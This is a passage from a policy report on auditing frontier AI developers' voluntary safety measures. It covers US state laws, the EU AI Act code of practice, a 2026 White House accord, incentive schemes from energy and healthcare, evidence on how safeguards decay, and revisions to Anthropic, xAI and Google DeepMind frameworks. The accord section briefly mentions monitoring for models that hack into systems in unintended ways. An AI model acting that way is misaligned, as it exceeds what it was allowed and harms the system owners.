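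Those standards would be useful for voluntary measures too. A registered auditor's report must state the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access or evidence. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. A contract for a voluntary audit could include the same terms.

SB 813 changed a good deal before it passed, and its versions show different ways a state can treat developers who exceed the legal minimum. An early draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let private organizations certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The June 2026 version instead proposed an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceed the legal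 minimum.

The enacted law contains neither. It makes an audit under a standard identified by the agency relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm. A developer could use a good audit in its defense, and an injured person could presumably use a bad one against the developer.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act (2024) relies less on companies' own promises. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, with stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk." The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and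 their physical infrastructure.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) fills in the details. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework, follow it and share it with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with exceptions, such as when they search for a qualified evaluator and do not find one.

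Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. When it opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate that they meet their duties under the AI Act, while other companies must show compliance by other adequate means. An auditor should therefore record a measure from the code as one way of meeting a legal duty. A company that drops the measure needs an adequate substitute, whether or not it has signed.

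Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which gives companies a modest reason to sign the code.

| Law | When it applies | Does the developer's own framework bind it? | Outside checks |
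|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | From January 2026 | Yes, for large developers | No required audit |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes, for large developers | No required audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Yes, for large developers | Annual independent audit from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | From August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Indirectly, through the code of practice | The Commission can evaluate models; the code provides for outside evaluators |

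### False claims about voluntary measures

Even when a company may legally drop a safeguard, it can break the law by lying about it. California and New York forbid all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Both states also forbid large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. California's civil penalty, however, applies only to large developers.

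These rules cover blog posts as well as frameworks. If a developer announced that it capped outgoing data on every system holding model weights but had forgotten the backup store, the statement would be false, although whether it was materially false would depend on the circumstances. The Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, can also apply to claims about risks that are not catastrophic.

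California and New York exempt statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An audit could support this defense, because a company that had its claim checked has better grounds to believe it. An audit could also defeat the defense, because a company can hardly repeat its claim in good faith once an auditor has told it that the backup store has no cap. An auditor should therefore collect a company's internal policies and its public statements about its voluntary measures, and note when the company learned that any of those statements were wrong.

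### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review describes four layers of controls and audits in it:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
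2. An internal team determines whether these controls operate as intended and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection actually work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

Finance and other regulated industries also use this arrangement. The external auditor examines whether the controls work as intended, including controls the company never published, so the audit covers more than a compliance review of a framework.

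But the accord leaves out most of what would make such an audit credible. As National Law Review points out, it doesn't specify who counts as independent, what qualifications auditors need, how they should test the controls or whether anyone will publish the results. It also doesn't set out what the board committee should do about a serious finding. A company could hire a friendly evaluator, give it a narrow task and truthfully report completing all four layers.

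The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding." It sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text raises the possibility of later making the four layers law. As of early October 2026, the companies had had only days to act on the accord, so it was too early to judge how they would implement it.

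The accord's commitments are voluntary under federal law, but if a company writes them into its framework, California law would require it to follow them. The accord's overlap with Illinois law will also grow in 2028, when the state will require large developers to have an external audit.

Federal requirements can also be loosened. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a review of frontier models before release, but participation is voluntary, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports.

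### Whether audits discourage voluntary measures

Audits could strengthen a company's incentive to promise little, because they make it more likely that someone will discover a broken promise. The utility that reportedly cancelled a security exercise faced a similar problem.

Suppose a developer already has a safeguard and is deciding whether to promise it in its framework. Let B be what the promise is worth to the company in trust and business, p the probability that someone finds it in breach, and F the cost of such a finding. Looking only at these factors, the company gains from making the promise if

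B > pF

An audit increases p. Suppose the safeguard has a 20 percent chance of lapsing each year. If one lapse in ten is discovered without an audit, p is 0.02. An auditor who finds nine in ten raises p to 0.18. If F is a single California penalty of $1 million, the expected cost rises from $20,000 to $180,000 a year.

The fine is under 0.04 percent of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold. So the fine alone should deter few promises that a company has a real reason to make, unless one lapse counts as many violations. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost much more.

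The calculation also assumes that B stays the same, but an audited promise should be worth more than an unaudited one because customers and governments have better reason to believe it. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, which suggests that they did not expect annual audits to hurt them badly. But they may have expected the audits to burden competitors more, so their support is weak evidence that audits do not harm voluntary measures.

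A developer that decides not to promise a safeguard may still keep it in place. Outsiders are then still protected, at least at first, but they have less information, and the company can later drop the safeguard without anyone knowing.

State laws somewhat limit how far developers can weaken their commitments. A large developer must address all ten topics in its framework, so it can't omit the security of its weights, and it must publicly justify material changes. SB 813 also creates no liability solely for failing to meet a standard under that law. But a company can still replace "we will" with "we may" and offer a bland justification. To discourage that, lawmakers would need to reward companies for making the stronger promise, as two older US schemes try to do for cybersecurity.

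### Rewards for electricity companies

In 2023 FERC, the federal energy regulator, issued Order No. 893, which lets electric utilities apply for better financial treatment of voluntary cybersecurity spending. The spending has to materially improve security, through advanced technology or a program for sharing threat information, and it can't already be required by the mandatory CIP standards or any other law. A utility therefore has to separate its voluntary measures from its legally required ones before it gets any money.

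Utilities normally recover an ordinary expense from customers without earning a profit on it. Under the order, they can spread certain cybersecurity expenses over up to five years and earn a return on the part they haven't yet recovered. If a utility spent $1 million, recovered it in five equal yearly parts and earned an invented return of 8 percent on the balance at the start of each year, it would receive

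0.08 × ($1,000,000 + $800,000 + $600,000 + $400,000 + $200,000) = $240,000

on top of the original expense. Part of this only compensates the utility for waiting. FERC had also proposed a higher rate of return on cybersecurity investments but left it out of the final order.

Spending is presumed to qualify if it goes toward joining a particular threat-sharing program or monitoring traffic inside the utility's own networks. The utility has to show case by case that any other spending qualifies. Recipients then file yearly reports on their investments and the costs. These reports can show that a utility spent the money as planned, but showing that the equipment made the network safer would require testing it.

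The incentive generally ends after five years, or earlier if the measure becomes mandatory. Network monitoring, which earned the incentive as a voluntary measure, will gradually become mandatory for many important systems under a standard that FERC approved in 2025.

It is unclear how many utilities have used the scheme. Each one has to apply and report, so it should be possible to count them from FERC's filings. But a count wouldn't show how many would have bought the same protection without the incentive.

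### Credit for healthcare organizations

Congress chose a different reward for healthcare, where good security practices can lead to more lenient enforcement. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs the security of health information in the US. A 2021 amendment to a related law tells the Department of Health and Human Services to consider whether an organization had "recognized security practices" in place when it decides on penalties or audits. These include practices based on NIST's cybersecurity guidance and on voluntary guidelines for the health sector. An organization that can show it had them in place may receive a smaller fine, an earlier end to an audit or milder settlement terms.

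The organization has to show that the practices were in place for at least the previous 12 months. The department's Office for Civil Rights explained in 2022 that the organization must have used them actively and consistently throughout that period, and that documents showing initial adoption were not enough. A hospital would get no credit for an intrusion detection system that it bought but never used, or that it installed the week after a breach.

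The amendment also addresses the fear that voluntary measures create new ways to fail. Evidence of recognized practices can help an organization under investigation, but the department can't increase a fine or extend an audit because an organization lacks them.

Uptake is hard to measure here too. An organization normally presents its evidence only when the department investigates or audits it, so one that follows the practices and never has a problem leaves no record. Hospitals may also struggle to judge what the credit is worth without knowing how often the department has reduced penalties, and by how much.

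| | FERC Order No. 893 | HIPAA amendment of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A return on certain voluntary spending | Possible leniency in penalties, audits and settlements |
| Evidence | An application showing that the spending qualifies, then yearly reports | Proof of consistent use for at least 12 months |
| When the company benefits | While it recovers the cost | Only if the department investigates or audits it |
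| Known uptake | Unclear, but filings should make a count possible | Unclear, and difficult to count |

The HIPAA approach would be easier to adapt to AI developers than FERC's. FERC can offer a return because it regulates what utilities charge, and no regulator sets the price of access to an AI model. A state that already fines developers could reduce the fine for those that prove they kept extra safeguards running for a year. The evidence HIPAA requires is also better suited to detecting whether safeguards have decayed, because it has to cover a period of use.

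The size of the reward would be a problem, however. A discount on California's penalty can't be worth more than $1 million per violation, which is little to a large developer. The presumption of reasonable care in the early draft of SB 813 could have been worth far more, since damages after a serious accident might be enormous. But people harmed by a certified model would have had to overcome that presumption to win their case.

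## How measures decay when nobody checks them

A safeguard that worked when a company installed it may protect much less a year later. This decay takes four forms. Suppose the owners of an apartment building voluntarily station a guard at the front door to check every visitor's identity.

- *Lapse*: the rule stands, but people stop carrying it out. The night guard gets tired of asking and waves visitors through.
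- *Dilution*: someone rewrites the rule to ask for less. The guard now has to check only visitors who "seem unfamiliar."
- *Withdrawal*: the owners drop the rule and remove the guard's desk.
- *Obsolescence*: the measure still operates, but the threat has moved. The guard checks every visitor, and thieves come in through the garage.

Anyone can discover dilution or withdrawal by comparing this year's house rules with last year's. Someone has to watch the guard or read the visitor log to find a lapse. Obsolescence would not show up in the rules or the log, because the guard is doing everything the owners asked.

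### Why measures decay

Lapses often begin when staff change. When the employee who ran a monthly check leaves, nobody may take it over, especially if the company never wrote down whose job it was. Busy people also drop tasks that seem to make no difference, and a measure against rare events nearly always seems to make none. Suppose, for illustration, that a building without identity checks has a 1 in 20 chance of a serious break-in each year. If the guard stops checking, the chance of no serious break-in over the next three years is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. The owners would probably not notice the lapse, and if they did, they might conclude that they had never needed the checks.

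The people who pay for a measure see its cost every month but almost never see its benefit, which encourages them to weaken or withdraw it. Competition adds to the pressure. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems for industries that try to police themselves. Companies can free ride, letting others pay to protect the industry's reputation. Poor performers can join a scheme to look better than they are (adverse selection). Once they have joined, companies can do less than they promised because nobody sees what they do (moral hazard).

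A company that keeps missing its own target has another reason to weaken it, since rewriting the target is an easier way to end the embarrassment than meeting it.

A safeguard can become obsolete even if nobody cuts corners, because attackers find new methods or the company buys equipment that the safeguard doesn't cover. In American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount* (2020), Troy Leach of the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the payment card industry's standard, said that a company whose security stays the same for many years should expect to fall behind because the attackers have improved.

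These causes are plausible, but showing that a measure has decayed requires checking it at least twice. If a defense contractor reports that it encrypts sensitive files and an inspector finds two years later that it doesn't, the contractor may have stopped or may never have started. Better evidence comes from fields where someone measured the same practice repeatedly.

### Card security between inspections

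Companies that handle payment cards agree by contract to follow the PCI DSS security standard and must validate their compliance every year. Some also have an interim assessment several months before the annual one, which can catch controls that have lapsed since the last inspection. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* pools interim results from Verizon and five other assessment firms. It counts a company as fully compliant if every control that applied to it was in place.

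Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier assessment, so a failure at the interim check usually means that something lapsed. In other cases, the earlier assessor may have missed a fault or the company may have added new systems.

| Year | Companies fully compliant | Average share of controls missing | Average share missing at companies that failed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% | 13% |
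| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% | 13% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% | 15% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% | 11% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% | 11% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% | 7% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% | 10% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% | 5% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% | 5% |

The share of companies that fully complied with card security rules halved between 2016 and 2019, recovered in 2020, and then fell to 14.3 percent in 2023. But the average share of missing controls was lower in 2023 than in 2016, so the low rate of full compliance does not by itself mean that card security was close to collapse.

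The last column reconciles the two. If f is the share of companies in full compliance and g the average share of controls missing across all companies, then the average among those that failed is

m = g / (1 − f)

provided that every company counts equally in Verizon's average. For 2016 this gives 5.8 / 0.446, or 13 percent, and for 2023 it gives 5.8's counterpart of 4.5 / 0.857, or about 5 percent. So many more companies failed in 2023, but each was typically missing much less. Full compliance is an all-or-nothing test, in which a company with one late scan counts the same as a company with no firewall.

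The starting year matters too, because a series that starts in 2016 starts at the peak and leaves out the earlier rise. Digital Transactions' *Nearly Two-Thirds of Organizations Fall Out of PCI Compliance a Year Later* (2015) gives the failure rates at interim checks from Verizon's 2013, 2014 and 2015 reports as 92.5, 88.9 and 80 percent. Full compliance therefore rose from under 10 percent to 55.4 percent before it fell.

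The companies also differ from year to year, so the trend doesn't follow any one company's controls as they age. Some of the samples are small. The percentages fit samples of 34 companies for 2022 and 63 for 2023, which would mean the latest drop was from 11 of 34 to 9 of 63. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 20. Verizon considers its 2021 results unreliable because the pandemic reduced the number of assessments, and it suggests that preparing for a new version of the standard distracted companies in 2023.

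The level of the figures is better evidence of decay than the trend. In seven of the nine years, more than half of the companies lacked at least one control, although nearly all had passed before. Digital Transactions also gives a more direct measure from the 2015 report: only 28.6 percent of companies were still compliant a year after a successful validation.

### Which card controls lapse

In 2023, 90.5 percent of companies fully met the requirement to encrypt card data sent over public networks. Only 47.6 percent fully met the requirement to test their security regularly, which had the lowest compliance rate every year from 2014 to 2023. More than a third of companies (38.5 percent) failed the control requiring vulnerability scans, about a quarter were behind on software patches, and a fifth couldn't show four external scans in the past 12 months.

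Companies were much better at keeping documents than at keeping the measures themselves in place. In 2023, 96.9 percent had the required policies and procedures for managing firewalls, but only 76.9 percent had everything in place for configuring them.

Companies miss scans for mundane reasons. According to Digital Transactions, they lose track of scanning when employees change jobs or leave, scan for external threats but not internal ones, or lose the report when they switch vendors. Security Management's *Payment Problems* adds that some companies wait until the month before a clean scan is due and then find problems they can't fix in time. Others still run equipment that its manufacturer no longer supports. Verizon gave a broader explanation in *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020), blaming a lack of long-term strategy and commitment from senior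 leaders.

Verizon has a financial interest in that diagnosis because it sells PCI assessments and consulting, and the other five contributors are also assessment firms. A summary sheet from Verizon (2024) prints the low figures for security testing and invites readers to contact their Verizon representative. Verizon also acknowledges that its sample may not represent all companies. These commercial interests are a reason to doubt the most alarming headline figures, but they don't obviously explain why testing does worse than encryption every year.

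The larger limitation is that PCI DSS is not voluntary, and these companies expected another inspection within months. The figures include no uninspected companies for comparison. A purely voluntary scan seems more likely to do worse, because it has no annual inspection to force companies into hurried repairs beforehand. It might survive better, though, because someone chose it and presumably wanted it.

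### Hand-washing under electronic monitoring

Hospitals offer evidence of what happens when checking stops. Caregivers often clean their hands less than half the times they should, even though they know that poor hygiene spreads infections. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of observations from 71 hospital units where staff wore radio badges that recorded each use of a sanitizer dispenser.

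UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that dispenser uses per bed per day averaged 28.4 in the 17 days before individual monitoring began and jumped to 46 when it started. Workers without badges showed no change, which makes it more likely that the monitoring caused the rise. Use kept growing until the 20th month, then declined, and three years into the project it was back to the level of the first month.

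The decline happened while the badges were still recording. Monitoring had raised compliance, but its effect was weakening, perhaps because staff got used to it or managers stopped acting on the data. The researchers estimated that at this rate hand-washing would return to its original level in ten years, although that projection extends far beyond the period they observed. They warned managers not to "monitor and forget."

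Some units then stopped monitoring individuals but continued to count how often people used the dispensers. Hand-washing in those units fell below its original level. UCLA Anderson Review reports a drop from 35 uses per day before the program to 28.4 afterwards, or about 19 percent. The article also gives 28.4 as the starting average for the whole study, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. The study's abstract confirms that compliance ended lower than it started.

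Results varied considerably between units. *The key to hand hygiene compliance*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that compliance rose under monitoring by nearly 55 percent on average and by 180 percent in the best case. After monitoring ended, compliance fell by as much as 75.6 percent.

The researchers suggest that monitoring had crowded out the caregivers' own motivation. On this account, people who once washed their hands because it was right had come to do it because a badge recorded it, and when the monitoring stopped they had less reason to wash than before it began. If so, auditors' temporary checks could leave a safety measure weaker than no checks at all.

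The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the decline itself. If a unit stopped monitoring because its managers had lost interest in hand hygiene, that loss of interest could also have reduced hand-washing. Choosing at random which units stopped would help separate the two explanations.

Fatigue can also cause lapses within a single day. An earlier study by Dai, Staats and two colleagues, also described in UCLA Anderson Review, covered 13.7 million opportunities for more than 4,000 caregivers at 35 hospitals to wash their hands. The caregivers washed their hands 43 percent of the time at the start of a 12-hour shift and 35 percent at the end, although their training, rules and dispensers were the same.

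Hand-washing is more like the tedious parts of security work, such as reading alerts or reviewing who has access to an account, than like a technical limit that stays in force until someone changes it. The study is therefore better evidence about the decay of tasks that people must repeat than about safeguards in general.

### Chemical companies without an outside check

Responsible Care, a US chemical industry program, is closer to the situation of AI developers because the industry wrote the rules itself. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, when public trust was low after disasters such as the Union Carbide plant accident that killed thousands in Bhopal, India. Every member had to adopt the program's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

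Members assessed their own progress each year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. The codes called for companies to keep reducing their waste and releases but didn't specify by how much. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." By the time of the first major statistical study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the program's requirements.

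In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared the program's members with other chemical companies. They used data on the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. The program grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each one by its toxicity:

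E = Σ w × e

where e is the number of pounds of a chemical that a facility released and w is the weight of that chemical. The weight was the inverse of the amount that triggers emergency reporting after a spill. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of business and subtracted the prediction from the actual total. A positive result meant that the facility polluted more than comparable ones.

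Companies with worse results for their type of business were more likely to be members. In the simpler statistical models, members also improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. A stricter model, which controlled for fixed differences between companies, showed no significant difference, but its estimate depends mainly on companies that joined or left the program during the study, and few did. King and Lenox concluded that there was no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and they advised caution about claiming that the program did harm.

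They also noted that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Their models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement. The codes also cover other subjects, such as emergency planning, on which members might have done better.

This is good evidence that a promise without outside checks can fail to change behavior, but weaker evidence of decay. The members' emissions did not get worse, and the study doesn't establish that they once followed the codes diligently and then stopped. Some may have adopted the program mainly for its name and never properly implemented it.

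In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a new management system had since replaced the codes and that a mandatory security program now included third-party verification. King and Lenox's data end in 1996 and so can't show whether verification improved anything. To find out, researchers would have to compare companies' emissions before and after certification with those of similar companies outside the program.

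King and Lenox contrast the program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear plants oversee one another. Joseph Rees had earlier judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than the program, and regulation limited the economic competition between them. It also had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders," independent people who can find out what a company is really doing.

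### Measures that last

Some measures last because they are automated. Once a payment system encrypts every transmission, nobody has to remember to do it, and encryption has one of the best records in Verizon's data. But automation doesn't remove the need for upkeep. Someone has to change the default settings and disable unnecessary accounts on every new machine, and the share of companies that had done this fell from 100 percent in 2022 to 87.7 percent in 2023.

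Other measures last because they save money. While Responsible Care showed no measurable benefit, the chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had improved mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. A factory that wastes less raw material has a reason to continue even if nobody inspects it. But the companies had to report their emissions publicly, so outsiders could follow the results.

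Habit can also keep a practice going, though not necessarily at a high level. The hospital workers without badges washed their hands about as often after the monitoring program began as before.

None of these cases clearly shows a measure staying effective for years without any outside check. Card companies have annual assessments, chemical companies publish emissions data, and the hospital dispensers were counting even where individual monitoring had ended. Unchecked measures that stayed effective probably exist, but they are hard to find because people have little reason to write about a safeguard that keeps working. Studies of decay are likely to overrepresent failures for the same reason.

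A voluntary measure should be more likely to last if it runs automatically, pays for itself or fits an existing routine. Many safeguards against severe AI risks have none of these advantages. Reviewing alerts takes people's time, and extra testing can delay a release without earning anything.

### How strong the evidence is for each kind of decay

The evidence is strongest for lapse. The card data show that companies often fail to keep all their controls in place between inspections, and in the hand-washing study, compliance declined over time within the same hospital units. These findings don't establish a general rate at which voluntary measures lapse, but they suggest that auditors should check repeated human tasks before automated ones.

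It is well documented that safety measures become obsolete, but not how often. Card theft is a clear example. An appendix to Verizon's 2024 report, written by an executive of the security company Source Defense, describes attackers who insert malicious code into the scripts that websites load from other companies. The code copies card details as customers type them in, so encrypting the details on their way to the shop doesn't prevent the theft. One such attack on an airline in 2018 affected 380,000 transactions.

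The new version of the standard requires companies to list and authorize the scripts on their payment pages. Before this change, a company could encrypt every transmission, pass that part of its assessment and still be exposed to these attacks. Source Defense sells protection against them, so its estimates of how common they are warrant some caution, but the method of attack isn't in dispute.

Organizations also withdraw safety measures, and an auditor shouldn't assume that this is always a mistake. *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Levin, Razon and colleagues, 2019) describes an intensive care unit that removed such a system after it failed. Keeping it would have cost money without protecting anyone.

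Responsible Care, a more worrying example, lost its Public Advisory Panel in 2000 and the panel's successor in 2006, according to Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, a critical essay on a personal website. Jennifer Nash explains in a National Academies chapter on trade associations that such codes emerged in industries that the public and government distrusted. Companies could plausibly drop parts of a code once that distrust eased, but these examples are too few to show that they usually do.

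The evidence for dilution in these fields is the weakest. Responsible Care replaced its original codes, but the industry called the change a modernization, and only a comparison of the two texts could show whether the new system required less. The new version of PCI DSS is stricter than the old one. Companies can sometimes meet one of its requirements with an approved substitute, which could weaken the rules. The share of companies using at least one substitute was 37.5 percent in 2015 and 25.4 percent in 2023, so there is no sign that companies increasingly use substitutes to avoid the requirements.

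That record offers limited reassurance about voluntary measures, because a frontier developer can rewrite its own framework when it becomes inconvenient, while a company that handles payment cards can't rewrite PCI DSS.

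## What has become of frontier developers' voluntary measures

Frontier developers have rewritten their safety frameworks several times since 2023, and some promises have become weaker. It is harder to tell whether the safeguards themselves have decayed, because there is much better public evidence on whether developers have weakened or withdrawn measures than on whether they have let them lapse.

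### Scores against the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and publish information about safety. The commitments were to last until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

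Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

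The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), while Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed next averaged 45.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Each company could earn one point on each of three indicators, for a total of 48 possible points. The five companies that scored above zero earned at most two points each, so the average can't exceed 10 out of 48, or 21 percent, and the lower figure must be right. The second-lowest average was 34 percent, for rewarding people who report flaws.

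These scores measure disclosure, so they probably understate what companies do. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Even detailed disclosures can be hard to score. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic published a long list of planned security controls and wrote that many were already in place, but did not say which.

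The scores can also overstate what a company has done. Eight of the 16 companies had no audio or image models, yet each received all four of the available points, out of a total of 30, for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

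The study covers a single cutoff date, so it can't show whether any company did better or worse over time. The companies' own revisions are more informative about that.

### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on promises to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presents this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

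Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge. Anthropic explained that its tests were too imprecise to establish whether a model had definitely passed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. It also argued, as the current version of the policy does, that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

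Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more revealing reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as writing that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Still, when a promise means that a finding would have serious consequences for the developer, the people who test the model have a reason not to find it, much as fear of fines reportedly led a utility to cancel a security exercise. This is a reason to change the promise, but it is at least as good a reason to have someone else run the tests.

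Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. She argues that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, and that companies writing their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. GovAI's reviewers also disliked the change at first, because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They later viewed it more positively, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow.

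The old pledge was also weaker than many people believed. The original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless and clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, 16 months before it withdrew the pledge, Anthropic broadened the exception in the policy's second version to cover any competitor that had reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky stressed that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but acknowledged that readers could easily mistake it for a binding promise.

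Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. An auditor would need evidence about competitors to check either promise, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information itself.

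GovAI found that Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in use. The company withdrew a promise about future models, though nobody can say whether it would have kept it. It also moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing its model weights, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. Its written commitments therefore offer weaker protection for later years.

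California law may do little to prevent further changes. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, which sets risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says it did this to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on its most important measures. If only the compliance framework counts as the company's framework under SB 53, the stricter promises in the older policy remain voluntary. An auditor therefore has to ask which document the company treats as its legal framework before deciding what the law requires.

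### Promises that became vaguer

Anthropic published its reasons for changing its framework and keeps a log of changes. Other developers have explained their changes less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent, so most of these frameworks promised little to begin with. Google DeepMind and xAI revised theirs during the study, and the researchers compared the versions. They also noted a commitment in an early OpenAI framework that has no real equivalent in current frameworks.

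| Developer | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Outside experts test the safeguards | The company "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI, February and August 2025 | The company notifies law enforcement immediately | The company "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | Staff will update the argument that a model is safe | Staff may update it if they consider this necessary |
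| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" oversees them |
| OpenAI, early and current frameworks | A dedicated team effort looks for new kinds of risk | No comparable commitment |

The wording in these cases is clearly weaker, but practice may not have changed. Google DeepMind's three councils, for example, may still meet every week. It would also be unfair to call xAI's whole revision a dilution. The earlier text was a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders, and the August version was more complete and included the numerical limit on lying.

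Google DeepMind made a more worrying change in version 3.0, which lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. Anthropic's old exception used similar reasoning, and so does Meta's framework, which applies its strictest threshold only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. This reasoning has some merit, because withholding an ability that everyone can already get elsewhere adds little safety. But if several companies set their limits by one another's models, standards can fall without any company deciding to lower them much. If, hypothetically, each new release could be 5 percent riskier than the riskiest model on the market, ten releases at that limit would raise the accepted risk by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

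### Disputed readings of the rules

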